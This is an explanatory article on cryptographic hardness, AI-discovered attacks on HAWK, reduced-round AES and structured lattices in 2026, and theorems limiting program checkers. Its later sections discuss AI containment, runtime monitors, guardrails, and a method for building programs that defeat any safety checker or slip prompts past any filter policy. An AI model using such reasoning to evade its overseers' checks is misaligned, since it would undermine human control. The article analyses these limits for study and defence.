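For attackers with limited power, the existence of one-way functions depends partly on whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the set of yes-or-no questions that an efficient program can answer. NP is the set for which an efficient program can check the evidence for a "yes". One question in NP is whether a function f gives the output y for some input beginning with 1, since anyone can check a proposed input by calculating f. If P equaled NP, an efficient program could answer that question, then find the second digit the same way, and so on. After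 about 256 questions it would have a complete 256-digit input, so no function would be one-way. A proof that a one-way function exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that cryptography based on hard problems is secure. It would mean that no efficient program solves certain problems in NP on every input, but the inputs where a program fails may be rare or hard to find. Cryptography needs problems that are hard when a computer generates them at random, together with their answers. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a public-key cipher on the task of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. In general, this problem is as hard as any in NP. But the lists in their cipher contained a hidden pattern that let the owner decrypt, and in 1982 Adi Shamir used that pattern to break the basic version. Even one-way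 functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, may not be enough for public-key encryption. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Minicrypt to a possible world where they exist but public-key encryption does not, so people who already share a key can communicate securely but strangers cannot.

A proof that P = NP would not necessarily break anything either. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an n-bit key counts as efficient, but on a 256-bit key it would take 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying every key. Knodel (2026) also says, in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, that the effect on cryptography would depend on how fast the programs were.

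P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. According to the newsletter thezvi, a claim circulated on December 4 that someone had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently answer every yes-or-no question that quantum computers can, and could therefore break RSA efficiently. Mark Chen of OpenAI denied that there was such a proof.

### The dispute over provable security

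Neal Koblitz, who helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes criticized the field's use of proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They wanted cryptographers to speak of "reductionist" arguments, because the word "proof" suggests a certainty that reductions do not provide. They also objected that authors often ignored how much security was lost in a reduction. In a 2006 sequel, they examined a well-known random-number generator with a security proof. They calculated that, at commonly recommended settings, the theorem protected only against attackers with a negative amount of computing time.

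Another objection was that published proofs are sometimes wrong. Bellare and Rogaway's 1994 method of preparing messages for RSA, called OAEP, entered internet standards partly because of its proof. Many people assumed that the proof covered attackers who can get chosen texts decrypted, but in 2001 Victor Shoup found that it did not. Other cryptographers soon supplied a proof for RSA, but its guarantee was much weaker. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk proposed HMQV, a faster version of a protocol that Menezes had helped design, and published a proof of its security. HMQV left out a check on incoming public keys. Menezes found attacks that the check would have stopped, and mistakes in the proof.

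Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He defended exact definitions and proofs, and his title likened the critics to post-modern skeptics of science. After Koblitz repeated the criticism in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007, Goldreich, Krawczyk, Jonathan Katz and others wrote letters of protest. But Goldreich himself did not defend every proof. Many proofs treat a hash function as perfectly random, and in 1998 he, Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi had shown that a scheme proven secure this way can be insecure with every real hash function. The three disagreed so much about what this meant for practice that each wrote a separate conclusion.

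Both sides accept that the theorems are conditional, but they disagree about whether proofs make engineers more or less careful. HMQV supports the critics, because its designer removed a safeguard that he thought the proof had made unnecessary. The history of OAEP is more favorable to the defenders. Shoup could find the gap because Bellare and Rogaway had written down exactly what they claimed to have shown, and engineers learned from the search for a repair which property of RSA they were relying on. Much of the critics' case is that every proof should report its security loss, as Bellare had also urged.

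### The energy needed to try every key

Trying every possible key for a 256-bit cipher would take more energy than anyone could collect. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. At the temperature of empty space, that minimum is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. A computer that erased only one bit for each of the roughly 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ keys would use 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would yield 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, so the search would need the mass of about 17 million Suns.

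The argument has gaps even for a plain search. In theory, a computer can avoid erasing information. A quantum computer could also use a method Lov Grover published in 1996 to find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, although at a billion steps a second that would still take about 10²² years.

More importantly, the calculation applies only to attackers who try keys one at a time. The letter-swapping cipher has too many keys for such a search, yet people solve it by hand. A 2,048-bit RSA key is the product of two primes, and there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size, but the best known factoring methods exploit patterns in arithmetic and need only about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, steps. Physics doesn't limit how few steps a better method might need.

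### What AI found in HAWK and AES

A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography on the internet. No such machine exists. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. But attackers can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if a large quantum computer is built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore been selecting replacements, which cryptographers try to break.

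The security of HAWK, a signature scheme, depended on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST competition, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that several copies of the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working together, had found a much better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on organizing the project. One copy dismissed the central idea as unworkable, but another made it work.

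Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it in an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find one until the model did. For a small test version of HAWK, the number of steps needed to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the two versions meant for real use, The Hacker News (2026) reports reductions from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² basic operations. These attacks are still impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original strength, which would reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction.

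The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29, about 17 hours after the attack became public, although the newsletter qtonicquantum notes that they had known about it since June. Nobody had deployed the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of known tools. Confidence that a problem is hard rests on failed attempts to solve it, and HAWK shows that specialists can try for two years and still miss an attack within reach of existing methods.

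The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES that uses 7 rounds instead of 10. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind, but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and the attacker to do about 2⁸⁹ operations. The model found the method in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The results were stronger for a lesser-known cipher called LEA. Against a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds, the best published attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

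Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key methods. A cipher designer can keep adding messy operations until nobody can untangle them. Public-key encryption needs a problem with enough structure to give the private key's owner a shortcut, and mathematicians have found only a handful. An attacker can sometimes exploit the same structure.

### Factoring and multiplication

AI also helped to set factoring records. In September 2026 PostQuantum.com, a website about the new ciphers, reported that Claude had been used to factor RSA-896, a test number of 896 binary digits (bits), 16 days after the factoring of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. The record set in 2020 was 829 bits. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, mentions an Anthropic researcher who broke a weaker RSA key in 10 days with Claude and spare graphics chips. By the standard formula for the fastest known method, a 2,048-bit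 key takes tens of billions of times as much work as an 896-bit one. These records do not threaten keys of the recommended size, but they are a concern for old equipment that still uses shorter keys.

*The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recounts that in October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply two n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Mathematicians had widely believed that n log n was the best possible. The saving is far too small to help break a cipher, but the belief about multiplication rested on the same kind of evidence as the belief that factoring is hard, namely that nobody had found a faster way.

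In November, OpenAI also proved that a related calculation, the Fourier transform, needs about n√(log n) steps in a restricted model of computing. Cryptographers want a similar minimum for factoring, but it would have to be far larger and apply to every kind of program.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

NIST's main replacements for RSA, both standardized in 2024, are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both rely on a lattice problem called learning with errors. Suppose an attacker wants to find two secret numbers, s₁ and s₂, and sees equations such as 3s₁ + 5s₂ = 4, where only remainders after division by 17 count. Two exact equations are usually enough to find the secrets. If each right-hand side may be off by 1, the attacker has to find values that nearly fit many equations at once. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows how to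 do this efficiently.

In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who could solve random cases of this problem could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain other lattice problems. Merkle and Hellman's cipher had no such proof. Regev's theorem covers equations with random coefficients, which require large keys. ML-KEM and ML-DSA shrink their keys by using coefficients with a repeating algebraic pattern. A mid-sized ML-KEM public key is 1,184 bytes, while one for FrodoKEM, a comparable scheme without the pattern, is 15,632. A similar theorem covers lattices with the pattern, but the security it offers depends on problems about those special lattices being hard.

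On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of these structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The older attacks take exponential time. According to *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, a Slovak report on Root.cz, a version of the main claims was also published in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

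Anthropic's new algorithm is better only for very large problems. For example, if a hypothetical old attack took 2 to the power n/4 steps and a new one took 2 to the power (log₂ n)³, then at n = 512 the old attack would need 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2⁷²⁹. At n = 16,384, the old attack would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one only 2²⁷⁴⁴. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) cites three independent researchers who said that Anthropic's attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

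The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its own assessment the same day. It estimated that attacking the standards would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports. The attack, the group wrote, "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". The group expected the attack to improve, but it remains unknown whether improvements could ever make it practical at the sizes in use. If NIST enlarged the standards in certain ways, their strength against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

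Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and its other three papers increased its confidence in them. It still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

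Daniel Bernstein, who designed Poly1305, had already criticized the reasoning behind ML-KEM. His cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the scheme's official analysis from when it was called Kyber, according to which the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure. This described only the attacks known at the time, and the November algorithm does use the structure. Bernstein (2025) had also argued on a mailing list that other attacks had improved by more than 10 bits, and that NIST should withdraw its claim that ML-KEM is as hard to break as AES.

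Even when a proof links two problems, progress on one may not lead to an attack on the other. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (Gupte, 2026) presents a fast quantum algorithm that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found in a conversation with Gupte. A known reduction turns learning with errors into a version of the problem that the algorithm solves. But the reduction produces far fewer quantum samples than the algorithm needs as input, so Gupte concludes that the algorithm does not attack learning with errors. An attack would first require an algorithm that needs fewer samples or a reduction that supplies more.

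### Warnings from governments and companies

On December 2, US agencies issued two statements that seemed to conflict. The NSA wrote that AI companies had reported findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called these, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. But it also signed a joint statement with the national cyber director's office and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, argues that the statements are about different risks, because attackers can't read the traffic today but are already collecting it.

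The agencies did not name the affected systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA referred to several companies and did not change its advice to adopt the lattice standards, so it's unclear whether the agency meant Anthropic's papers. The newsletter thezvi asserts that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made other, unpublished discoveries, which the public statements do not confirm. It also says that Google and Mozilla announced plans on December 3 to move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

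After assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) wrote on December 3 that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards" and urged organizations to adopt them faster. An October NIST plan would discourage the older public-key methods after 2030 and forbid them in federal systems after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST now intends to bring this schedule forward but has given no new dates. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies endorsed the government's guidance.

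### Which standards stand

No public result had broken a current standard at its recommended key size by early December 2026.

| Method | Used for | Relies on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Bulk encryption | No known shortcut through its scrambling | Stands; the new attack reaches 7 of 10 rounds and is impractical |
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on keys | Structured lattices | Stands; less long-term confidence |
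| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | Stands; less long-term confidence |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | Stands; the lattice results do not affect it |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Keys and signatures | Factoring and discrete logarithms | No public break at recommended sizes; a large quantum computer would break them |
| HAWK | Signatures, as a candidate only | A lattice problem | Withdrawn |

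SLH-DSA descends from Lamport's scheme. Its signatures are large, but it needs only a good hash function, so it lacks the kind of algebraic structure that the lattice algorithm exploits.

The review group recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace the cryptography. It also recommends hybrid connections, in which two computers agree on one key with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then combine them, so that an attacker has to break both methods. This protects traffic if one method fails, even if an AI company already knows about the weakness and has not published it. It does not help if both fail, and a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve method.

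The group also wants AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Chris Peikert, a member, had made a similar request in November, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Without such reports, outsiders learn only about successful attacks and cannot tell whether an AI model spent a thousand hours failing to break a standard or never tried.

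## Theorems about what no checker can decide

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, though cryptographers believe it is. For some other problems, mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve them, even with unlimited time and memory. These results limit defenders more than attackers. A defender facing a possibly cleverer opponent could try to check each program the opponent supplies and run only the safe ones, but no checker can sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe. How much this matters depends on whether a checker needs to sort every program, which was the main issue in a 2021 dispute over whether anyone could contain a superintelligent AI.

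### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it is often easy to tell which. A program that counts from 1 to 10 finishes, and one that keeps adding 1 with no stopping point does not. It is harder to tell with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that there is no such number. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, notes that there is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is still unproved, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

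In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program would stop on that input.

1. Write a new program, G, that takes the text of a program as its input.
2. G uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H reports "stops", G goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", G stops.
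4. Now give G its own text. If H reports that G stops, G runs forever. If H reports that G runs forever, G stops.

H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. A programmer could patch H to give the right answer about G, but the patched checker is a different program, and the same steps produce a new G that it gets wrong.

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, though many individual cases may still be easy. One example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it does, but waiting alone can't prove that a program will never stop.

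### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same limit applies to any question about a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, if the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. For example, it applies to whether a program ever deletes a file, but not to whether the program has more than a thousand lines, which a computer can check by counting.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file. To find out whether some program T stops on an input I, write a new program that runs T on I, with T unable to touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when T stops on I. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works if the forbidden act is sending a password or opening a network connection.

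Pérez-Acle proves that for a rule of the form "never do this", a checker can eventually confirm every violation but cannot confirm every case of compliance. If the rule is never to delete a file, for example, seeing a program delete one proves a violation, but a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still delete a file on the next. Secrecy is harder to check. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If the two reports match so far, they may differ later, and if one is shorter so far, it may catch up. A checker can confirm neither every leak nor every case of compliance with this rule.

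### Whether an access right can leak

Security researchers met this limit in the 1970s, when they tried to analyze how operating systems control access to files. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented access control as a table. Each row is a user or a running program, each column is something they might use, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. If certain rights are present, a command adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command lets Sam create a file and own it, and another lets him give Joe the right to read it.

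Before giving Joe that right, Sam might want to know whether it could later reach people he doesn't trust. Harrison and colleagues call a table safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. (Sam should first remove himself from the table, since he can obviously give the right away.)

The commands contain no loops and no arithmetic, yet together they can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In the proof, each square of the tape becomes a user. The symbol on the square becomes a "right" that the user holds over itself, and each user owns the next one along. One more right marks the machine's position and current state. Commands carry out each kind of step the machine can take, and one creates a new user when the machine reaches a new square. The right that represents the machine's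 final state appears only if the machine reaches that state, so a general test for leaks would solve the halting problem.

Harrison and colleagues also used a universal machine, which can run any program, to find a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can judge every starting table. The problem can therefore remain undecidable even for one particular system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" identifies two restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. If each command makes only one change, an algorithm can always determine whether a right can leak. But then no command can both create a file and make someone its owner, so the model is too weak for real systems. If no command can create anything, the question is also decidable, but answering it probably takes exponential time. The paper says its undecidability result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating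 systems verification", who would have to work on restricted or individual cases.

In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed that one restricted model, the take-grant model, was easy to check. It represents users and files as dots in a diagram and rights as arrows between them. If Alice has a "take" arrow to Bob, she can copy any right he holds. If she has a "grant" arrow to Bob, she can give him any right she holds. The only other rules let users create new dots and give up rights.

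Suppose Alice has a take arrow to Bob, and she can read a file that he wants to read. Bob can't take the right from Alice because the arrow runs from her to him, but he can get it if she helps. He creates a new dot, with take and grant arrows from himself to it. Alice takes a copy of Bob's grant arrow and uses it to give the new dot the right to read the file, and Bob then takes that right from the dot. When every dot can act and everyone cooperates, a right can pass between any two dots joined by a chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A computer can look for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the diagram, even though users can create as many dots as they like. The model's limitation is that administrators can't write their own commands.

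### Detecting viruses

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied the same reasoning to viruses, which are programs that infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of themselves. Suppose a detector D could always tell from a program's text whether it was a virus. Cohen described a program that runs D on its own text and infects others only if D reports that it is not a virus. The program therefore spreads if D clears it and infects nothing if D labels it a virus, so D cannot always be right.

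The detector has to make a mistake, but its designer can choose which kind. Labeling Cohen's program a virus blocks a harmless program that nobody needs, while clearing it lets a virus through. As a practical compromise, Cohen suggested a detector that catches many viruses but misses some and flags many programs that are not viruses.

Perfect detection would be undesirable under Cohen's definition, because a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form that a computer can run, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen also observed that any particular virus can be detected and any particular detection method can be evaded. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of this work, calls defense against viruses infeasible in large classes of systems. But the computer scientist David Evans argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017)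 that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because engineers can redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They suppose that people have confined the machine perfectly while testing it, and ask whether anyone could then verify that it was safe to let out.

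In their model, the machine runs a program R on an input D, which is the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. This requires two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
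- Control(R, D) uses Harm(R, D) to decide what to do. It blocks R if the result is TRUE and lets R run if the result is FALSE.

To show that Harm cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues define a program called HaltHarm(T, I). It runs a program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches that procedure. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would return TRUE if T stops on I and FALSE if it does not. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible, so the harming problem is undecidable (their Theorem 1).

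Theorem 1 is about a checker that must handle every program. Assumption 2 connects it to superintelligence. Because the paper places no limit on the complexity of the program R or of the world D, it assumes that R can imitate a universal Turing machine and that D covers every input such a machine could receive. The language of R must also contain at least one operation like HarmHumans(). Corollary 3 is that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it. According to the paper, the best anyone can hope for is an error rate that is very small but never zero.

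The corollary rules out only a gate that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. A gate that blocks everything would prevent all harm in this model, and so would one that allows only a short list of runs people have verified. Neither counts as containment under the paper's definition, because both stop harmless runs. An error rate above zero is therefore unavoidable only if blocking a harmless run counts as an error.

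The theorem doesn't rule out every strategy for guaranteeing that an AI never acts harmfully, since a machine that nobody switches on meets that guarantee. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, interprets the theorem as ruling out all such strategies. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation, but they object that it would mean giving up the machine's benefits.

### The reply from Cambridge

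The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied the month after publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and researchers have verified much larger programs, including an operating system.

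The reply also rejects Assumption 2, because a builder could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with a pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons. CSER expects that a superintelligent system would likewise choose routines that help it solve its problems and are likely to finish.

CSER is right about the theorem, but whether it is an obstacle for a single program depends on whether the input can vary. If the input is fixed, the halting problem is no obstacle, because the answer is either "yes" or "no" and a program that just prints the correct word will do, though people may be unable to find out which word is correct. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the input can vary, questions about even one fixed program can be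 undecidable, as in the 1976 result about access rights. An AI that ran whatever code it received, with full access to its surroundings, would be a program of this kind. The builder therefore has to choose both the program and what it can do with its input.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They wrote that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and can't be useful for containing superintelligence. A superintelligent machine would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This seemed unavoidable to them if such machines were to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

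This is a judgment about engineering, and no theorem supports it. It also rests on a confusion between the power to compute anything and the power to do anything. Consider a program that runs any code a user submits but can affect the outside world only by showing text on a screen. It can simulate a universal Turing machine, so nobody can always predict whether the submitted code will finish. But proving that the program never unlocks the building's doors is easy, because it has no instruction for doing so. A hospital pump with a fixed dose limit stays within that limit whatever program chooses the dose. The halting problem matters only when the result of an unrestricted computation determines whether something dangerous happens.

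The argument about usefulness is stronger in another respect. A machine that helped to stop an epidemic would have to influence the world, and real harm is not a single operation like HarmHumans(), since even text on a screen can harm people if they act on it. Nobody has written an exact definition of harm that a checker could use, and a checker would need one even if every question about programs were decidable. CSER itself warned that complex AI systems could be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

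AI systems now commonly write and run programs, which makes arbitrary subroutines harder to avoid. Pérez-Acle studied a gatekeeper that must approve or reject each program an AI assistant submits. Out of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6 percent of those whose behavior could be settled broke a safety rule. An 8-step trial run missed up to 30 percent of the unsafe programs at the longest length tested, but a 128-step run missed none. Undecidable cases therefore seem to arise rarely by chance. But Pérez-Acle also gives a method for turning any checker into a program that defeats it. An arbitrarily capable adversary would submit such programs, so the results for random programs offer little reassurance.

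### Checkers that reject some safe programs

Software engineers routinely deal with undecidability by using checkers that make mistakes in only one direction. In many programming languages, a type checker examines a program before it runs. It tracks whether each value is a number, text or something else, and rejects the program if an operation doesn't fit its values, such as multiplying a number by a word.

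Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and, if it finds one, multiplies 5 by "apple". A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to know whether that error would ever happen. A type checker finds the faulty multiplication in the text and rejects the program without settling the conjecture. It would also reject a program in which that multiplication runs only if 1 equals 2, although the error could never happen. It can finish quickly because it examines only the text and doesn't predict what the program will do.

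A checker is sound if every program it accepts has the required property. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out sound checkers, because they may reject programs that also have the property. Programmers tolerate these false alarms because they can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it passes. Harrison and colleagues gave an early example, a test for the grammars of programming languages. Any grammar that passes is unambiguous, though a grammar that fails may still be unambiguous. Most programming languages have a grammar that passes. Harrison and colleagues hoped for a similar test for access rights but couldn't find one that covered realistic systems.

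Pérez-Acle proved that every sound safety checker fails to approve infinitely many safe programs, including one only slightly longer than the checker itself. That program looks for evidence that the checker approves it, and opens a safe if it finds any. A sound checker can never approve it, so the search goes on forever and the safe stays shut. The program is harmless but has no use. In practice, the important question is whether a checker accepts the programs that people need. Pérez-Acle describes several systems that accept this kind of trade-off:

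| Mechanism | How it works | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | Accepts an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe | Some safe extensions |
| Proof-carrying code | Checks a proof that arrives with the program | Safe programs that have no proof |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks a forbidden operation when the program attempts it | Knowing in advance whether the program will finish its work |
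| Ethereum's gas budget | Charges for each step and stops the program when the budget runs out | Long computations |

A runtime monitor avoids prediction altogether, but it can block only the operations that pass through it.

### Machines built to halt

A time limit also makes the question decidable. If a program can run for at most an hour, a checker can run it in isolation for an hour and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can be right about every program and always finish much sooner than that. If a checker always finished well within the hour, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

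Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about them is decidable. A program that repeats an earlier state of its memory will loop forever, so a checker only has to run the program until it halts or repeats a state. But a program with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose designing AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. They assume a "judge", a program that decides whether the AI's output for a given input is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no checker can tell for every AI whether it will always satisfy the judge. But an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always stops. If its inputs have a fixed length, a checker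 could test it on all of them. This is infeasible in practice, because there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each.

More practically, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it, and substituting an acceptable standard reply for any output the judge rejects. Every output then satisfies the judge, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge. They say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

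AI agents complicate the proposal because they call a network repeatedly until they finish a task, which may never happen. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They argue that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This is true only if the length of the input is also limited. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and output something forbidden if T has stopped by then. This program halts for every n, but deciding whether any n produces the forbidden output requires deciding whether T ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every T.

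*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier for a sufficiently expressive AI system can be infallible, accept every safe system and run in a practical amount of time all at once. Designers therefore have to give up at least one of these properties, and the paper describes containment strategies as ways to choose a position within this trade-off.

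### A limit on trusted AI

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under their definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

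In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the AI system to find out whether the program itself will stop. If the system answers "yes", the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops. A safe system can't answer "yes", because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and a person who trusts the system can prove that it does. So the person can solve a problem that the system can't.

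The same thing can happen between two people. Alice can't truthfully say, "Alice will never say this sentence." If Bob trusts her to be honest, he can truthfully say it about her. This doesn't show that Bob is more intelligent than Alice. Likewise, a second AI system could give the right answer about the program that defeats the first.

Panigrahy and Sharan emphasize that their result depends on strict definitions, and it may not hold under looser ones that are still useful. Under their definitions, a system that fails a single puzzle about itself does not count as AGI. Their definition of safety also covers only false claims, so the theorem does not show whether a system could be kept from taking harmful actions. They proved a similar limit for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers.

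### Guardrails

AI companies use guardrails, filters and rules that block forbidden requests and actions. Some guardrails inspect the programs that an AI agent tries to run, and Rice's theorem applies directly to these. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for a set of dangerous programs defined by their behavior, no algorithm can block every program in the set and nothing else. A finite list of banned programs also fails, because the set is infinite. These theorems still allow a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones.

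In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, made a broader claim about prompts, the text that users send to an AI system. Vassilev assumes that an organization has a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The main theorem is that, for any checker, there is a true statement it can never verify. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced in June that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against adversarial prompts.

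The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The checker can't verify that every program that outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than n bits. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits usually takes a long one. Suppose n is a million and the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt. Writing down the number one million takes only 20 bits, so the search program could be much shorter than a million bits. But it would print a prompt that only programs longer than a million bits can output, which is a contradiction.

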